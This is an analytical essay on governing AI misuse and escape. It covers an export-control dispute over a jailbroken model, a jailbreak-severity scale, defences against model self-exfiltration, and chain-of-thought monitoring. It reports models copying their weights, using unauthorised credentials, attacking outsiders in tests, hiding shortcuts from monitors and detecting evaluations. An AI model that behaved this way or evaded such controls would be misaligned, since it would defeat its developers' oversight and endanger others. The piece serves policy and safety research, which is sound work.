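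If those tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 security executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter to Lutnick. But the government's concern had some basis, because Anthropic's own rules for Fable 5 block the automatic generation of exploits, and a safeguard had failed to enforce them. Officials who knew what Mythos 5 could do had reason to wonder what else the same method might allow.

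The choice of target is harder to defend. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, although Anthropic's tests found the same behaviour in GPT-5.5. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as vindication. None of this proves a political motive, but a rule based on the operation would have applied to every company whose model performed it.

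### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public notice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the department has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Using one to cut off all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented.

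Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. That provision is an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Germans. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

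Neither provision settles whether someone who uses a model has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify. But a Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

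The government had some arguments available. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and describes a frontier model as just the kind of dual-use item they exist to govern. The government could also have argued that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that programmers can likewise reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

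Rozenshtein called the order's legal framework "facially plausible" but doubted that it covered ordinary remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such access.

Rozenshtein also suggested a narrower theory, in which an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. An order based on this theory would have regulated the operation, so Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available for essays and spreadsheets and withheld only the exploits. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular outputs. A narrower order would have relied on Anthropic's classifiers to separate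 exploits from everything else, and the government doubted that the classifiers could do this.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted it a week later.

### The classifier that ended the dispute

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. Lutnick said in a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout* that the negotiations had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in service worldwide on 1 July.

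Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. By the company's count, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That praise also covers the old safeguards, which the department had treated as inadequate two weeks earlier.

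The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not measure how well the new classifier handles others. The practical gain in security was probably small too, because the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

The new classifier flags programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restricted. Anthropic promised to refine the classifier. It chose a wider safety margin for a successor, Fable 5.1, because that model was better at hacking. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though it still blocked more than Opus 5 did.

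Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic itself wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts.

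### Four categories of security work

After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. These categories are more specific than most proposed laws on the subject.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block every request |
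| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; installing security patches | Allow |

Each prohibited activity helps attackers much more than defenders, is plainly criminal, or can do very great harm. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them, such as techniques for evading antivirus software, and says it may change the list. Fraud that involves no hacking, such as an ordinary email scam, falls under other classifiers or none.

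### The same request in a different category

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The tester breaks in, gains wider privileges and moves from machine to machine, as a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and "under what authorization". Neither can be determined from the words of a request alone, as is also true of requests to locate a photograph.

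OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows that the answer to a request can depend on the user's account. The user asks for working code that exploits a published flaw, to check that a repair works. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. The user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses even the verified defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for more closely vetted users, prepares the attack and tests it on a local server.

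A request's risk category can also change as other companies' models improve. Anthropic aims to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models would not easily find. If those models can find a flaw, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, so that somebody fixes it. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw in March but three rival models can by September, a request to find it moves from high-risk to low-risk, although neither Fable 5 nor the request has changed. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, observes that a capability that is advanced today may later become commonplace defensive practice.

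This makes sense as a measure of danger, but it is hard for a classifier to apply. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to check some code doesn't know what flaws it contains, and a classifier can't identify them from the request alone. How hard a flaw is to find becomes clear once the model has found it. The output classifier would then have to estimate how hard it would be for other models to find, including some released after the classifier was trained.

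### Scoring a jailbreak

During the June dispute, the two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from level 0, which is merely informational, to level 4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

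- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however broad or easy it is. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports Anthropic's examples of a level 4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and a level 0 one, a standard tutorial example of a database attack.

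Anthropic also applies the scale to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large, because the model would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems that nobody knew to repair. If the jailbreak had worked only on that one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth. Assessors could still have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

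If someone uses the same jailbreak on a model today and the model again finds Log4Shell, it has done exactly the same thing as before. But the jailbreak is at level 0 this time, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

The Amazon report would probably also rate at or near level 0, since every model Anthropic tested could do what Fable 5 did. That rating may be right, but Anthropic benefits from it, drafted the scale after the order, and ran the tests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support a shared scale but object that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models and have an incentive to understate the severity. They propose that an independent body do the grading.

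Software security has had a comparable scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating its history. For years US agencies set repair deadlines by a flaw's score, which did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to the internet. The federal cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach. The draft jailbreak scale likewise does not score deployment, although a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers can do much more damage than a jailbroken customer service chatbot. The newsletter favors having an existing standards body own the scale and suggests OWASP, a software security group. The newsletter's author is a founding member of OWASP's own AI scoring project.

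### What a statute could name in advance

A law regulating this operation by name would be hard to word. A ban on finding vulnerabilities would also stop defenders from looking for flaws to fix. Limiting the ban to vulnerabilities that no widely available model can find would match the danger much more closely, but what the law covered would change with every major release. Somebody would have to test the leading models regularly and publish the results so that developers could tell what the law required of them.

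The shifting baseline is less unfair to developers than it may seem, because other companies' models generally improve, which tends to shrink the set of forbidden discoveries. A developer that relied on last year's results would be too strict rather than break the law. The greater problem is that one careless company could loosen the rule for everyone. If it released a model that found a new class of flaws for anyone who asked, or published such a model's weights, its competitors could lawfully offer the same capability.

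A statute could avoid much of this by naming only the stable part of the list. Writing ransomware and sabotaging a water system were harmful in 2021 and still are, whatever other models can do. For penetration testing and exploits, the law could require authorization, as computer crime statutes already do for human hackers. It could leave the changing baseline to an agency with the staff to test models, and require the agency to date and publish each revision.

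The power to suspend a model needs a threshold too. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. So, as with the European ban on intimate images, one successful jailbreak should not be enough. A law could require a minimum severity level, have an independent assessor determine the severity, and give the developer a deadline to repair the safeguard first. In the Log4Shell example, the assessor would also have to specify the date whose available tools count. The natural choice is the date of the assessment, because a suspension is meant to prevent future attacks.

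### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic offers authorized users and everyone else different versions of the same model, and the safeguards make a large difference to hacking performance. On tests of skills such as exploit development, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5, because of the fallback, scored only about as well as Opus 4.8. On ordinary office work or programming that does not trigger a classifier, Fable 5's customers get the stronger model.

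Access to Mythos 5 began with Project Glasswing, a program for companies and other organizations that defend important software and infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported in June that Anthropic planned to start a broader trusted access program later. A self-employed penetration tester could buy Fable 5, which blocked the main work of the job, but had no obvious way to get Mythos 5.

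OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, has a middle level for such people. As of May 2026 it worked like this:

| Access | Intended work | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General use | None beyond standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs | OpenAI verifies the user as a defender |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorized penetration testing and similar work | Stronger verification and closer monitoring, in a limited preview |

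At the middle level, the classifiers block requests less often, but the safeguards still block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. Both individuals and organizations can join. Since June, those with access to the most permissive models have had to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole a verified account would also gain its permissions.

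The two companies' top levels differ less than their names suggest, because in both cases customers pay or qualify for fewer refusals. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, only more permissive about security work. Mythos 5 is likewise no more capable than the model underlying Fable 5.

Verifying a user's identity is only part of authorization. A licensed tester with a contract to attack one bank can direct the same tools at another. OpenAI acknowledges that broader access will require more confidence in which systems its users are targeting and whether the owners have agreed. A developer could ask testers to prove they control a target before attacking it, for instance by placing a code on the server. Companies that issue website security certificates already use this kind of check. It would work for a company testing its own website, but less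 well for a researcher looking for flaws in a widely used program, who has no single owner to ask.

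## Self-exfiltration, an operation the model performs on its own

A model could perform a forbidden operation that nobody requested. One example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights, without authorization, to a place its developer does not control. Like an open-weight model, the copy could run without the developer's safeguards, and it could keep running after the developer switched off the original.

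A classifier that reads users' requests can't reliably prevent self-exfiltration, because the request may be innocent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running programs, to fix a slow training job, and the agent copies its own weights elsewhere while doing so. No user has done anything to justify a ban, and a court cannot fine a model. The law can only sensibly hold the developer responsible, although the developer is also the victim.

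The engineer works for the developer, and the model may be months from release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. A rule that applies only once a company puts a product on the market would miss the first two stages.

### An escape, a theft and an ordinary copy

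The same file-transfer command may copy a model's weights from a company's main server in three cases, only the last of which is self-exfiltration. In the first, a hacker takes a copy using a stolen password. In the second, an agent sends a copy to the company's new data centre, as an engineer told it to. In the third, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug sends a copy to a server it has rented.

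To distinguish self-exfiltration from legitimate copying, an investigator needs to know who started the copy, whether anyone authorized it and who controls the destination. Most of this should be in the developer's records, so authorization is much easier to check than it is for penetration testing.

Some cases are mixed. If an employee secretly tells an agent to send the weights to a competitor, the employee has committed the theft with the agent as a tool, so ordinary laws on trade secrets and computer crime can apply. In another case, an agent might start extra copies of itself on the company's own servers for a purpose nobody approved. This is not self-exfiltration because the weights never leave, but the developer has still lost track of what its model is doing.

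### What the EU, California and New York require

Three sets of rules mention self-exfiltration or something close to it, but none directly prohibits a model from exfiltrating itself. The first is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers the most advanced models. The other two are California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

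| | Must the developer report an escape that injured nobody? | Deadline for reportable incidents | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes | 5 days | Security measures, and no further development or use if the risk is unacceptable |
| California | Only in limited cases, mainly involving deception | 15 days | A published plan that large developers must follow |
| New York | Only in limited cases, mainly involving deception | 72 hours | A published plan that large developers must follow |

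The EU code defines "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as their "access or transfer" from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". Using one term for escape and theft is practical, because a company that finds its weights on an unknown server may not know at first how they got there. Read literally, the definition is too broad, because "unauthorised" describes only the other actor. It would cover an agent that sends weights to a new data centre on an engineer's orders. A regulator is unlikely to read it that way, since the code's security commitment concerns unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft.

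The code also requires every signatory to assess the risk of "loss of control", where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists self-replication as a possible source of this risk. Self-replication is broad enough to include an agent that starts unapproved copies on the company's own servers.

Measure 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) comes closest to a prohibition. Signatories may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This could stop a company from training a model that keeps trying to escape. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them, although it must justify both the criteria and the decision to the European Commission's AI Office.

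California's statute includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Exfiltration of weights and loss of control are reportable "critical safety incidents" only if they cause death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some of the reportable categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

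Suppose the bug-fixing agent copies the weights to a rented server on Monday, and security staff notice at once and delete the copy an hour later. A company that has signed the EU code would have to report this by Saturday. In California, the duty would depend on how the agent behaved. If it disguised the file to get past an alarm, the developer would probably have to report the incident. If it openly used a password left in a script, the developer could argue that nothing reportable had happened. California's rule is a poor one for an early-warning system, because other companies could learn a lot from an escape caught in time.

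New York's definitions are nearly identical to California's. The two states also use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The plans may matter more than the incident reports. In both states, a large developer must explain in its plan how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties", and how it manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use. It must then follow the plan, so a state could penalize a company for leaving its weights less secure than it had said, even if no model had tried to copy them. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by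 default every three months.

### Calls for a ban

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people supported in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 and gave a similar ban as an example. Neither document is binding.

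The Beijing proposal concerns what a system can do. Read strictly, it would cover any model that can write programs and operate a rented server, since those abilities are most of what copying requires. Such a ban would apply to the whole model and forbid many useful coding agents that had never tried to copy themselves.

A ban on the operation could be much narrower. It might make a developer liable whenever its model moves the weights out of the developer's control without human approval. Prosecutors would not need to prove intent, which matters because usually nobody at the company would have intended the escape. But a company facing a large fine for every escape has a reason not to look for one. The EU code tries to reduce the fear of liability by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A statute could go further by reserving its heaviest penalties for companies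 that lacked basic controls or hid an escape, and reducing penalties for those that report promptly.

### Controls that work whatever the model intends

The developer has a great advantage in enforcing such a rule because the weights start out on its own computers. The security measures in the European Commission's code protect the weights from employees, hackers and models. The code's definition of an insider threat explicitly includes a model that exfiltrates itself.

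The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights. It gives access only to the people and programs that need it, and reviews that access at least every six months. An agent that repairs the company's website doesn't need to read the weights, so the storage system denies it access, no matter what reason the agent gives or what it plans to do. If someone with access copies the weights to a device that the company does not manage, the system raises an alert. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key, which the developer can store in a separate security chip.

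Isolation limits what an agent can do if it gets past one of these barriers. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives it only certain files, programs and network connections. A sandbox for testing code may need no internet connection.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data can slow self-exfiltration because the weights are large. A file of size S sent at rate R takes S / R to transfer, so one terabyte of weights (a trillion bytes) sent at R bytes per second would take a trillion / R seconds.

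| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3 years |

An answer to a typed question is only a few kilobytes, so a strict limit on outgoing data need not affect ordinary conversation much. But the limit has to apply to the total across all connections from the servers that hold the weights. If it instead allows 10 kilobytes per second on each of 1,000 connections, an agent that used them all could copy the whole file in about 28 hours. Compressing the weights would also shorten the transfer. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, mainly to protect its weights from human thieves.

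Logs let investigators establish which account started a transfer and where the data went, but they do not stop the transfer. The developer should store them where its agents cannot change them.

An outside inspector can check much of this without understanding the model, by comparing the register with the company's storage, asking which accounts can read the weights, and trying to send a large dummy file out of the network. False positives also do little harm. No customer needs a chatbot to copy its own weights, and if the system blocks an engineer's legitimate transfer, the engineer can ask a colleague to approve it.

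These controls have weaknesses. Agents that train and install models need some access to the weights, so a company that gives agents more of this work has to trust more programs. A company can require human approval for every transfer to a new location, but approval becomes a formality if an engineer sees 200 requests a day.

A sandbox is also software, so it has flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes the breach as autonomous. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes another incident that summer. AISI had given agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a few runs they acted against real people, beyond what their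 task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. Attacking outsiders is different from copying weights, but both incidents show that an agent can do serious harm before anyone has released the model.

Securing a model's weights has no purpose once the developer publishes them, and the EU code ends the duty to secure them at that point. The code also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would do better to download the stronger model. It means the duty will cover fewer models as open-weight models improve.

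### Whether models can copy themselves

Copying is easy if nothing protects the weights. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models access to their own files and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. The models followed an instruction and did not have to get past any security, so the results provide little evidence about escape from a guarded server.

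AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tests the steps a model would have to complete to survive on its own. It would have to obtain money and computing power, get its weights out, install itself on a new computer and keep running there. The researchers wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups covering these steps and tried them on five models. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine when they used only the hardest versions.

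If the ten attempts are independent, a model that fails 93% of the time has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In a real company, the first failure might set off an alarm and prevent further attempts.

The models could rent servers and get weights out past simple security. They had more trouble passing the identity checks some services require and setting up a copy that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

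AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put success on its self-replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023. Success rates on separate tasks overstate the chance of completing the whole sequence. A model that needed four steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, would finish about 13% of the time. But those results are a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since then, so a developer should not rely on a current model being unable to complete these steps.

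### Whether they would try

A model that can copy its weights may never do so unless told to. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, studied this in December 2024. Its researchers gave models a goal to pursue at all costs, then let them find documents stating that the developer would soon replace them with a model that had a different goal. The models also found what looked like their own weights and a way to copy them to another server. OpenAI's o1 attempted the copy in about 2% of runs. The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

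Newer tests measure whether an agent will use access it was not given, a possible first step toward self-exfiltration. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3%.

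This large improvement suggests that training can greatly reduce the behaviour, but access controls are still necessary. A company that ran 10,000 similarly tempting tasks could still expect about 310 violations from Mythos 5.2. Most would probably be shortcuts to finish an assigned task, unrelated to escape. But an agent that finds a password and uses it to complete its work has still crossed the same boundary that protects the weights.

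### Monitoring what agents do and write

Access rights are not enough in every case, because some agents have good reasons to handle weights or credentials, so developers also monitor what their agents do. Ordinary security software tracks files and network connections. Developers also commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

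An agent's actions alone can be ambiguous. An agent that opens a file of passwords may need one to install an update, or it may be preparing to exfiltrate itself. Its written reasoning, called a chain of thought, often shows which. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends monitoring this reasoning in addition to using existing safety methods. It also warns that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers train models could make it less useful.

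OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes, similar to the one in Anthropic's biology classifier. The others are, in order, a reviewing model, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. The later layers are needed to reduce the number of alerts that people must read. If a company's agents took 10 million actions a day and the first layer flagged 0.1% of them, it would produce 10,000 alerts a day. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report that outside testers found gaps in an earlier version of this monitoring.

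OpenAI has also begun to publish what it finds. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The reporting is voluntary, and the company decides what to include. Regulators could still use the framework as a template for reporting incidents that hurt nobody, which the two state laws mostly leave out.

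### Why a rule should not punish suspicious reasoning

A law requiring a model's written reasoning to contain few signs of planned misconduct could backfire, as an accident at Google shows. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

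A monitor that relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed 112 of every 1,000 before the accident and 364 of every 1,000 after it. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought it had improved. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A legal limit on suspicious reasoning would push developers towards the same mistake, because the easiest way to comply would be to train the model to write something else. California's rule on deceptive models carries a milder version of this risk. The duty to report starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the model's reasoning may be the best evidence that it meant to deceive. A developer that reads less of that reasoning will have fewer incidents to report. Regulators can counter this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring and not treating more reports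 as a sign of a worse company.

Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful even without such mistakes. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. They expected its foundations to erode unless developers intervened. Seven months later, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

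### Models that suspect a test

A test of whether a model will misbehave is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real work. In 96% of runs of one of AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

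A model may consider that it is in a test without believing it, and may behave well for other reasons, but a good result is then harder to interpret. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials, in 960 of them the model considers that it may be in a test, and it never tries to copy its weights. If suspicion had no effect on behaviour, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate of attempts was below about 0.3%. If suspicion might have prevented every attempt, only the other 40 trials count as evidence, and the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

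The same problem affects the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox tests. Anthropic says that suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better recognition of tests, though the published figures do not show how much.

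Developers can get better evidence from real work than from tests, because an agent fixing a real bug for an engineer has less reason to think the task was staged. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic in addition to running its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Regulators who want to know how often models try to gain access they were not given should ask for the results of those audits and how much of the traffic they cover.

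## What enforcement by classifier and monitor costs, and where it cannot reach

A developer that enforces a rule on one operation inside a general model has to check nearly all of its users' exchanges with the model to find a tiny number of forbidden requests. Because those requests are so rare, even an accurate classifier flags far more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. It can also miss a harmful project split into requests that each look harmless, and someone who has downloaded the model can run it without the classifier.

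### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a general model handles 100 million exchanges a day, and in 100 of them the user seeks real help with a forbidden operation. A classifier catches 95 of those and flags 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for Anthropic's weapons classifier. The other numbers are invented for illustration. The classifier would flag 50,000 exchanges a day, and 95 of those flags, or about one in 526, would be correct.

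Let b be the share of exchanges that are harmful, d the chance of catching a harmful one, and f the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. The chance that a flag is right is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Because b is only one in a million here, the result depends almost entirely on f. Raising d from 95% to 100% would add five real flags a day. For half the flags to be right, the developer would have to cut f from about one in 2,000 to about one in a million.

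Judging a monitor without allowing for how common bad cases are is an example of what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict an AI system's misconduct, allows for this by assuming 8% of cases are bad. Under its more lenient standard, a useful monitor misses at most a quarter of bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that only just met this standard would wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. If one case in a million were bad, about one in 37,000 of the same monitor's flags would be right.

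### What a flag can justify

A flag that is usually wrong can still justify blocking a single answer. In the example, someone sending 20 messages a day would have one wrongly blocked about every 100 days. But mistakes are not spread evenly. If all of them fell on the 1% of traffic that concerned biology, the classifier would wrongly block 5% of that traffic, and a biologist sending 20 messages a day would have one blocked every day.

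Human review is much more expensive. At five minutes per flag, reading 50,000 flags would take about 4,200 staff hours a day, or 44 hours for each real case. Developers therefore add a second automated check. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would receive about 585 cases a day, one in seven of them real. Reading them would take about 49 staff hours. The second check would also dismiss nine or ten real cases a day that the first one had caught.

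A legal penalty for a user needs evidence beyond the flag, since a prosecutor who relied on flags alone would nearly always accuse an innocent person. If a law fined developers only for the harmful requests they let through, they could protect themselves by blocking more requests, including harmless ones, without penalty.

A regulator would also struggle to count the harmful requests that got through. In the example there are five a day among 99.95 million unflagged exchanges, so someone reading exchanges at random would have to read about 20 million to find one. The regulator therefore has to estimate the detection rate from planted test requests, and the estimate will be accurate only if those requests resemble what real offenders ask.

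### Evidence from a whole account

A developer can improve these odds by waiting for several flags from the same account. Suppose the 100 million exchanges come from 10 million accounts with ten exchanges each, and ten of those accounts send all the harmful requests. If the developer acts only on accounts with at least three flags in a day, it will catch practically all ten. If false flags are independent, it will wrongly act on about one harmless account a week.

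False flags on the same account are not independent, because someone who works on viruses will trigger the classifier repeatedly. If the accounts include 10,000 virologists, each with a 5% chance of a false flag per exchange, about 115 of them will reach three flags on a given day. The developer will then act on about 125 accounts a day, of which only about 8% will be harmful. That share is still about 40 times higher than if the developer acted on single flags, and 125 accounts a day is few enough for people to review carefully.

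If one flag is enough to mark a whole session, longer sessions are more likely to cause false alarms. An agent that works through 100 steps, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag, has about a 5% chance of at least one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, therefore set their monitor's threshold by whole sessions. Like the probe in Anthropic's biology classifier, the monitor reads a model's internal activity. At a threshold meant to flag no more than 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. The monitor should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary work, but a company with a million sessions a day would need a false alarm rate far below 5%.

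Evidence tied to an account is useful only if opening another account is difficult. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that rotating accounts takes time and payment details, and that developers could make it harder with stronger identity or payment checks. Those checks would also apply to millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

### Harmful results from harmless-looking steps

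The natural reply to users who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps is to judge the whole conversation.

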